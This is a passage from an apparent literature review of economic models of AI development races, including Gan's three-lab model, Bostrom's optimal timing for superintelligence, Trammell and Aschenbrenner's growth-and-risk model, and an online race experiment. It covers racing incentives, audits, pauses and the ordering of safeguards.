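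Whether better safety research can eliminate the racing equilibrium depends on how the danger begins. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to how far firms go beyond it. If safety research moves at 99 percent of the firms' top speed, racing firms pull ahead of it very slowly, so both the danger and the advantage of racing become small together. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium for a range of hazards, however close safety research comes to the top speed. Better safety research then makes an agreement to slow down easier to sustain, but the firms still need one.

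If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, the advantage of racing still shrinks as safety speeds up, but the hazard stays the same. With a hazard of 8 percent and the profit rates above, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety moves faster than 60 percent of top speed. Nobody knows which description fits AI better. A technology with a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe use would resemble the fixed-hazard case.

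The firms' interests can also conflict with safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that in some cases where the hazard is constant and both equilibria exist, the firms do better by cooperating to take turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

A company's best internal model can be well ahead of the one it sells. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each capability becomes public, earns money and creates danger only after a lag, so a firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead before its rival notices. If the lag is ten months and safety advances at half speed, the lead amounts to five months of full-speed progress, and the firm keeps profiting from it after the rival joins the race.

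The longest lag at which pacing is possible rises with the hazard. With the same illustrative profit and discount rates, it is about ten months if the hazard is 6 percent a year and about three and a half years if it is 8 percent. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag. Hidden progress does the most harm when the hazard is only just large enough for the firms to prefer pacing, because even a small advantage from cheating then tempts them.

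This gives companies a reason to accept an outside evaluator inside their laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could track internal progress and report it before release. Reporting would shorten the lag but would not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

### How much competition speeds up three labs

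Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible, but they don't quantify how much faster rivals go than they would under a shared limit. Gan quantifies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three labs that advance from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. The single developer in Gan's work on risk ceilings follows the same path.

The labs hurry to win the commercial prize, since each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. They also hurry because a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss from the added danger, which is a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

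Their combined effect appears in the size of the safety benefit that a lab requires before it will accept another month of delay.

1. Delay costs the lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because profits arrive later.
2. It costs another 2.5 percent because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize.
3. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its delay removes, so it waits only if a month removes at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, of cumulative hazard.

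A common rule delays all the labs together, so none falls behind the others and the full reduction in hazard counts as a benefit. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 points. The table shows the results when one or both forces are absent.

| Forces at work | Share of computing power for research | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Probability of catastrophe |
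|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 8.3 points | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 2.75 points | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 0.75 points | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 0.25 points | 5.8% |

Racing labs reach the last milestone in 18 months, and labs under the common rule take 69. The labs can still progress with a research share of 0.06 percent because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so they have about 2,900 times as much by the end. A milder rule that may delay the last milestone by at most 12 months reduces the probability of catastrophe less, to 47 percent.

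These figures follow from chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and fits the contest to an assumed research share of 50 percent. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra time, the labs would not slow down even under the common rule.

Gan also reports a case in which the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed and 3.8 percent under the common rule. The gap between racing and the rule is therefore 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier case. Racing labs accept a month of delay if it removes 1.7 points of hazard, which is about seven times what the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the earlier case.

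The contest explains more of the gap if one removes it before the hazard externality. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, so the contest explains only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. In the 25 percent case, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds more strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

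The model doesn't work if the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then make the labs race faster than Gan assumes, and no positive reward for winning would fit the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are between 5 and 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race with little safety work, so they may understate the probability that the model needs. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that low can't use these results to blame the contest for most of it.

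### One firm's restraint and audits without a speed limit

If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement when the rule binds all three labs. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab's own smaller contribution to the danger, since by Gan's formula the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals did not react.

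One lab's restraint achieves so little partly because of two assumptions in the model. Each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period, so it cannot promise to stay slow for as long as the others do. Danger also adds up across labs, so the other two still add to it by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, only the most advanced firm creates danger. A leader that slows down removes danger immediately, and its rival may pace with it after catching up, whereas a follower that slows down removes none. In practice, the value of unilateral restraint therefore depends on whether the firm is ahead and whether others respond.

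Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accept safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. The model implies that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits can reduce the risk if they lead labs to do more safety research, but the labs respond by racing harder. If every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also follow a common rule on research, the probability is 4.1 percent.

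Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Stafford and colleagues similarly found that safer technology can encourage riskier behaviour, though in Gan's model the added speed cancels only about a quarter to a third of the improvement.

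Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that audits could help sustain an agreement on speed by revealing hidden progress, an effect the model does not cover. But the accord contains no agreement on speed and does not require companies to publish audit results.

### When a larger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a disaster, however large, does not make rivals hold back in a race to deploy AGI first. Suppose deployment costs 10 and succeeds safely with a probability of 80 percent, and the winner takes the whole prize. A developer then prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. The size of the disaster does not affect this threshold because both developers suffer the disaster whichever of them deploys. If the loss from a disaster is 100, deployment has a positive expected value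 only when the prize is worth more than 37.5, so developers deploy for any prize between 12.5 and 37.5 even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss is 1,000, that range extends to 262.5.

A developer that believes its rival is less careful has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 75 percent chance, and a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, it is willing to deploy even without a prize. Tan proposes making a developer that deploys unsafely liable for the damage, or sharing the prize with whoever comes second.

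The result depends on the assumption that someone is about to deploy anyway. Tan compares leading only with following, not with both developers waiting, on the grounds that the race is already under way. When both can wait, the size of the danger matters again. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, and a high enough hazard rules out the racing equilibrium.

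### Why the models disagree about information

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain pacing more easily when they learn of each other's internal progress sooner, and Gan finds that full publication slows labs to the pace of the common rule. These results are compatible because the models differ in what firms learn and how they can respond.

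| Model | What rivals learn | How they can respond | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's strength | By choosing a safety level, once | Usually more risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing game | Each other's progress, sooner | By changing speed at any time | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping game | That a rival has stopped, sooner | By stopping for good | Usually less risk, sometimes more at moderate trust |
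| Gan | All capability findings, at once | By choosing a research share, once | Labs slow to the common pace |

In the 2013 model, a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In the pacing game, a firm can also reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste, so information about the rival's conduct makes a conditional promise credible. This effect drives the pacing game but is missing from the 2013 model. The pacing game, in turn, leaves out the alarm that drives the 2013 model, because its firms fully know each other's capabilities from the start and cannot discover that a rival is closer than they thought.

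In Gan's model, full publication ends the contest because no lab can get ahead, and it also removes the hazard externality. Every finding reaches every lab immediately, so extra research raises the danger from all three labs' systems. A lab considering more research therefore weighs all the added danger against the benefit of earlier profits, the same tradeoff as under the common rule.

This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that part. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. The model includes the risk that developers lose control of their systems but omits the risk that outsiders misuse published findings. For DNA synthesis, where misuse is the main concern, publishing everything could remove the reason to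 race and still make the world more dangerous.

A real disclosure can have several of these effects. When a company publishes test results for an unreleased model, a rival may learn both that it is close behind and that the company has not sped up. The rival is then tempted to cut precautions because it is close, but it can also stay slow because the company has not sped up. It is more likely to cut precautions when little time remains to respond, since the rivals are then close to making a single final choice, as in the 2013 model. Because progress accelerates in Gan's scenario, reports that arrive three months late would hide little progress at the start of the race but could hide half of the race's total progress at the end.

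## Models of when, and in what order, to develop a risky technology

Developers in a race go faster than they would if each took into account all the danger it creates. Even for a single careful decision-maker with no rivals, standing still would not necessarily be safest, because people would remain exposed to existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, while they waited for something better.

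### Why speed can lower the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask what rate of technological growth gives civilization the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss. They find that this rate is typically above zero and could easily be high.

An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the reasoning in steps. It begins with pure state risk, so the hazard rate *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*. Civilization passes through each level once, and the time it spends there is inversely proportional to its speed *v*. The total is therefore

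cumulative risk = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the probability of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Suppose that some stretch of progress takes 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. It adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, which is about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the same stretch takes 25 years and the chance is about 5 percent. People living through the acceleration might well think it was making the world more dangerous, since the hazard rate may climb sooner than it otherwise would.

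This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, the total hazard over time is usually infinite, so catastrophe eventually happens whether or not development temporarily speeds up. A permanent halt has the same problem, because any constant hazard above zero adds up without limit.

### How wealth pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner decides how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive and the hazard rises. Once people are rich, extra consumption adds little and they have a better future to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard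 falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution.

The result depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last. When it is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the last. In the model, civilization has a chance of lasting only if *γ* is above 1. Macroeconomists often estimate *γ* to be between 1 and 2.

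In the 2024 paper's illustration, *γ* is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and then declines slowly, by about 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. The probability of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by 0.7 percentage points.

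A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and a high peak lies ahead. That depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. In the illustration, a permanent halt at a risk of 0.1 percent a year would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the growth path carries in total. Someone could reasonably prefer the halt if they care about the next two centuries, but not if they care about the next hundred thousand years.

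The model also assumes that the planner responds to danger as well as possible. Real governments may respond late or badly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. Their argument does not support opposing regulation, because growth reduces risk in the model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

A further exception arises when some safeguards, such as laws and norms, mature at a pace nobody can speed up, because the result assumes that acceleration applies to everything that affects the hazard, including the safeguards. In one of the paper's examples, these safeguards cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time in years, while more advanced technology always raises it. Civilization has a chance of surviving if technology grows like the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows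 faster than linearly. Acceleration does harm here because dangerous capabilities advance faster than their safeguards, which is a problem of ordering.

### When speed adds danger of its own

So far the hazard has depended on the current level of technology. Step risk comes from advancing the technology, and it depends on how steeply the hazard rises with the speed of advance, *v*. If the hazard is proportional to *v*^*ζ* and the time spent on each step is proportional to 1/*v*, then the risk per step is proportional to *v*^(*ζ*−1).

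At *ζ* = 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as with step risk in Gan's model and in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology. At *ζ* = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Step risk could rise this steeply if, for example, regulators can examine only a few new technologies at a time, or if developers start the next experiment before they understand the last one.

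With both kinds of risk, the best speed lies between the extremes. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.1 percent from the existing state of technology plus 0.4 percent × *v*², where *v* = 1 is the normal pace. Dividing this hazard by *v* gives the risk per normal year's worth of progress.

| Speed | From state risk | From step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
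| Half of normal | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Normal | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Twice normal | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.85% |

The safest speed here is half the normal speed. It would be twice the normal speed if the coefficient on step risk were 0.025 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

The December 2025 version of the paper makes the same point in general terms. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate can be finite if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less cumulative risk, while above it, faster growth increases that risk. If there is no state risk, halting is safest.

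Wealth moves the point at which acceleration starts to increase total risk, because a planner who sees danger rising with speed will spend more to contain it. With the values in the 2024 illustration, once the planner is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration increases total risk only if the hazard rises with more than the fifth power of speed. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed cuts the risk per step by about a third, whereas without the extra safety spending it would double that risk.

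These figures make speed look better than it should, though, because they rest on the assumption that one safety effort covers every experiment under way, however many there are. That holds for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They present this part of the model as an illustration and say that other plausible models would probably give different results.

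### Choosing a launch date

Often the decision concerns one dangerous step, and the planner has to choose when to take it. Suppose that launching a technology today would cause a catastrophe with probability *P*₀, and that safety work reduces this at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years the launch risk is

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(−*kt*).

Until the launch, everyone also faces a background hazard *m* each year, which a successful launch ends. The probability of surviving both the background hazard and the launch is e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

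Consider waiting one more short interval. Safety work lowers the launch risk at the rate *kP*. The background hazard destroys, at the rate *m*, a future that would have gone well with probability 1 − *P*. Waiting pays as long as *kP* is larger than *m*(1 − *P*), so the best moment to launch comes when

*P* = *m*/(*k* + *m*).

If the launch risk is already below this level, the best delay is zero. Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment has an equivalent rule. The table uses *P*₀ = 50 percent and *m* = 1 percent a year.

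| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Launch risk at the best moment | Best delay | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50% | None | 50% |
| 2% a year | 33% | 20 years | 54% |
| 5% a year | 17% | 22 years | 67% |
| 10% a year | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 50% a year | 2% | 6.5 years | 92% |

Moderate progress in safety work justifies the longest wait, about 23 years when *k* is a little over 3 percent. When safety work is very slow, a year of it removes less risk than a year of background hazard adds, so waiting is not worthwhile. When it is very fast, researchers complete most of it within a few years. At moderate speeds, each extra year is worth the wait, and it takes many years to bring the risk down.

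A long optimal delay therefore does not imply that safety research is going well, and a short one can mean that research is either excellent or nearly useless. To set the length of a pause, a policymaker needs an estimate of *k*, and that estimate matters most when progress is slow.

The best delay depends just as much on the background hazard, *m*. At *k* = 5 percent, lowering *m* from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent raises the best delay from 22 years to 65. Which risks to include in *m* depends on whose survival the planner has in mind.

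### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. For them, the background hazard includes death from age and disease, which is far more likely in any given year than the end of civilization. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

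The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when

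(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. The size of the medical benefit drives the answer. If success extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a threshold of 33 percent.

A launch at 96 percent risk would meet the threshold but could still be unwise, because waiting may be better. Bostrom's timing model has the same form as the example above, with *m* at 2.5 percent a year and a small hazard remaining after success. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model implies waiting about nine years and launching when the risk is 32 percent. A planner who accepted the same technical facts but counted only a 0.1 percent annual threat to humanity as a whole would wait about 65 years and launch at 2 percent.

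Bostrom adds other factors, such as a discount on future years and the possibility that a person values their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. These usually lengthen the best wait, but seldom by much. Appendix tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that, as in the example above, the best wait is longest when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. In one case where the value of extra years of life shrinks especially fast and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best wait is 4.4 years if safety work removes 0.1 percent of the remaining risk each year, 9 years if it removes 10 percent, and 1.6 years if it removes 90 percent. If the initial risk is 80 percent and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

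The practical advice comes from a version of the model in which the rate of safety progress changes. Researchers can study only precursors until AGI exists. They can then test the real system and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. A month of delay therefore adds the most safety just after the system becomes available and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach that point quickly, in some cases sooner than developers otherwise would, and then pause for a few months or years.

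This advice assumes that safety research works best once advanced systems exist. If researchers can do most of the important work on weaker systems, or if they need decades to build institutions, hurrying through the early phase does more harm than Bostrom estimates. The plan also requires someone who can stop at the critical moment. A developer with a lead of a few months can pause for about that long before a competitor catches up. Bostrom acknowledges that the lead may be too short and suggests that the United States and China might then agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

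In another version, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. The system takes a new test each time safety work has cut its risk by another 20 percent, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. These tests can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they still add value in most scenarios, unless the people in charge have already decided to launch.

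Bostrom is also wary of badly designed pauses. If governments impose one too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully more than evidence that pauses usually fail.

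### Objections to counting only years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says that the paper takes one perspective and leaves the other for later. Häggström considers this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste while saying it is not a recommendation, and policymakers may take the argument literally.

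The restriction affects how the model treats extinction. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in the model could equally stand for the fraction of humanity that dies, so a 97 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations would see a large difference, since in the second case the survivors could rebuild.

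A second objection is that people want things other than more years of life. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mention wanting their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström adds that most people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a small risk of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year lifespan.

Bostrom replied in the forum discussion that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He thinks a wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. Another commenter defended the focus on living people by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. That finding supports giving future people less weight than some philosophers do, but not ignoring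 them entirely.

One critic in the same discussion argued that this reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom's threshold rules out the slimmest hopes, since it requires a launch to have at least about a 3 percent chance of success. But a generation that believed it had a 5 percent chance would have met the threshold. It would probably have failed, and then nobody now alive would have been born. This is the strongest reason to treat the model as an account of one set of interests.

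Bostrom largely accepts that description. In the replies, he presents the analysis as one part of a more complex moral view, worth working out separately because ethics is complicated. He does not claim that it is the correct view overall.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström thinks unanimous agreement is too much to ask, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgeon can set out the tradeoffs and leave the decision to the patient. This answers the charge that the analysis takes the choice away from people, but the comparison also supports Häggström's view, since no surgeon may operate on a patient who has refused.

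### Which technologies should come first

All these models concern how fast to develop technologies in a given order, but a planner may also be able to change the order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

To see how pace and order interact, suppose that a risky technology will arrive in year 5 and its safeguard in year 10, and that the main danger falls in the years between.

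| Change in speed | Risky technology arrives | Safeguard arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |
| Both twice as fast | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | 2.5 |
| Both half as fast | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 |
| Only the risky technology twice as fast | Year 2.5 | Year 10 | 7.5 |
| Only the safeguard twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 5 | 0 |
| Only the risky technology half as fast | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |

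Speeding up everything helps, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies, but speeding up only the safeguard helps more. Slowing only the risky technology closes the gap equally well, but people then wait five more years for any benefits it brings.

In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues developed Bostrom's idea of developing protective technologies first into a principle for governments and research funders, which they called differential technology development. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three classes that reduce it.

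Safety technologies, such as screening software built into a DNA synthesizer, make a risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies protect people from harm whatever its source, as a vaccine does whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less danger, as wind and solar power do when they replace coal.

The classes have different strengths and weaknesses. A safety technology protects only where people use it, so a malicious buyer will look for a synthesizer without screening. A defence also works against people who ignore the rules, but it may be expensive to provide for everyone. A substitute can spread through the market with little enforcement, but only if it is good enough that users switch.

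### Dual use, foresight and control

Many technologies fall into more than one class. Research into how viruses evade the immune system can help one laboratory design a vaccine and another design a more dangerous virus. A funder therefore has to compare how much a project speeds up the safeguard with how much it speeds up the risky technology. If it brings the safeguard forward by three years and the risky technology by one, the unprotected period shrinks by two years. If those numbers are reversed, the project lengthens that period by two years, even if its purpose is protective. Users may also respond to improvements in safety. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states deployed a weapon more readily once engineers had made it somewhat safer.

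The strategy also requires people to recognise which technologies are dangerous, and the history of refrigerants suggests that this is difficult. In the 1930s, refrigerator manufacturers began to replace toxic and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed excellent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Industry later switched again, partly to gases that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Each switch reduced a known risk and added one that people had missed or thought less urgent.

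The same history supports Sandbrink and colleagues' view that the principle can still be useful when a harmful technology is already widespread. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, after half a century of use, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. They could act because the danger was by then specific and measurable. Late action works much less well against a technology whose first serious accident could be catastrophic, so planners have to rely on forecasts in those cases.

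Poor forecasts make the strategy less effective but not useless. Suppose a funder picks the protective project 60 percent of the time, shortening the unprotected period by two years when right and lengthening it by two when wrong. On average, the funder shortens the period by 0.4 years. A funder who is right only half the time gains nothing on average, and would do better to support broad defences such as disease surveillance, which help against many threats that nobody has identified yet.

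The last difficulty is controlling technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that prohibiting technology went against the whole ethos of the industrial age and that invention could hardly be separated from the science beneath it. The essay argues, however, that control may not need to be permanent. If transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of better ordering could be quite valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought that much was feasible.

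Speeding up a technology is also easier than delaying one. A government or foundation can pay for a vaccine platform without anyone's permission, but to delay a technology it needs the cooperation of everyone who could build it. A funder who withdraws from one of ten laboratories barely slows the field, while the same money might double the effort on a neglected safeguard. But funding is not enough when researchers can't build the safeguard until the risky technology exists. Someone then has to hold back the technology's use while researchers develop the safeguard, and Bostrom's late pause is meant for this situation.

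## Experiments with people, language models and simulation games

The race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experimenters can test this by setting the payoffs and observing what people choose. Few researchers have run such experiments for a race in which going faster means taking fewer precautions. The most direct test is an online experiment from 2026.

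### A race between two strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. The game closely follows Han's 2019 model. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more in that round, whatever the rival does.

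| Player's income from the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It averages nine rounds, and nobody knows which will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

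At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A player who loses the race keeps their income from the rounds and faces no risk of a setback.

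The researchers publicly registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. Instead, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble had no detectable relation to how they played.

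The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and its participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that accounts for participants' backgrounds and the pairing of players. The three versions also ran one after another with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. So this is only weak evidence that people take more care when the danger is greater.

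The results differ greatly from the theory. In the model accompanying the experiment, if players strongly favour the choice with the highest payoff, nearly all play Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost none do at 90 percent. The model comes close to the data only when payoffs hardly influence players' choices.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one.

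The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. When the regression lets the effect of position depend on the previous moves, each step of lead does lower the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. This result is statistically significant only if the regression also includes the player's first move.

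The evidence that players copied their rival's last move is not conclusive either. The researchers had also planned a regression that gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe. In that regression, the effect of the rival's last move is smaller and just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

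A larger gap is that every participant had a rival and a prize to win. To show that competition reduces care, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that faced the same choices without a race. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, often found that people take more risks when the winner gets more of the prize or when they are unlikely to win. Those experiments support the general idea that competition reduces care, but few involved repeated choices in which a risky move also speeds up a technology.

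### Why the risk level may have mattered so little

The game's rules may partly explain why 60 and 90 percent produced the same behaviour. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds. The two rows in which a player makes a single Unsafe move are not from the paper and were calculated here from the rules.

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
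|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player makes one Unsafe move, rival makes none | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Each makes one Unsafe move | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

If both players always play Safe, each earns 9 units from the rounds and half the prize. If one player instead makes a single Unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and has 110.4 units before any setback. Because only one round in nine was Unsafe, the chance of a setback is 6.7 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 10 percent when it is 90 percent. The higher maximum lowers the player's expected earnings from 103 to 99 units, a difference of less than 4 units, or about 7 pence.

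The rival is left with about 9 units. The rival can force a tie by also making one Unsafe move, and can then expect 56 or 54 units. Both the first Unsafe move and the reply therefore have high expected returns at either risk level, which fits the copying in the data.

This explains why people would start playing Unsafe, but not why they kept playing it equally often in both versions. A player who chooses Unsafe in five rounds of nine and wins has a 33 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and a 50 percent chance when it is 90 percent. Someone who thought the whole race through would also respond differently in the two versions to a rival who always plays Unsafe. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind this rival and keeps about 17 units without any risk. Matching the rival in every round is worth 27 units when the maximum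 risk is 60 percent, but only 7 when it is 90 percent. Participants either did not see this or did not care enough about a few pence to act on it.

### Earlier patent races

Economists have studied behaviour in races for longer, though usually without a safety choice. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001; journal version 2002) tested a 1987 theory of patent races. The theory predicted that leaders would invest more than followers and that the race would approach a monopoly as the gap widened. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were still within reach, and wide gaps did not produce a near-monopoly. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with the theory.

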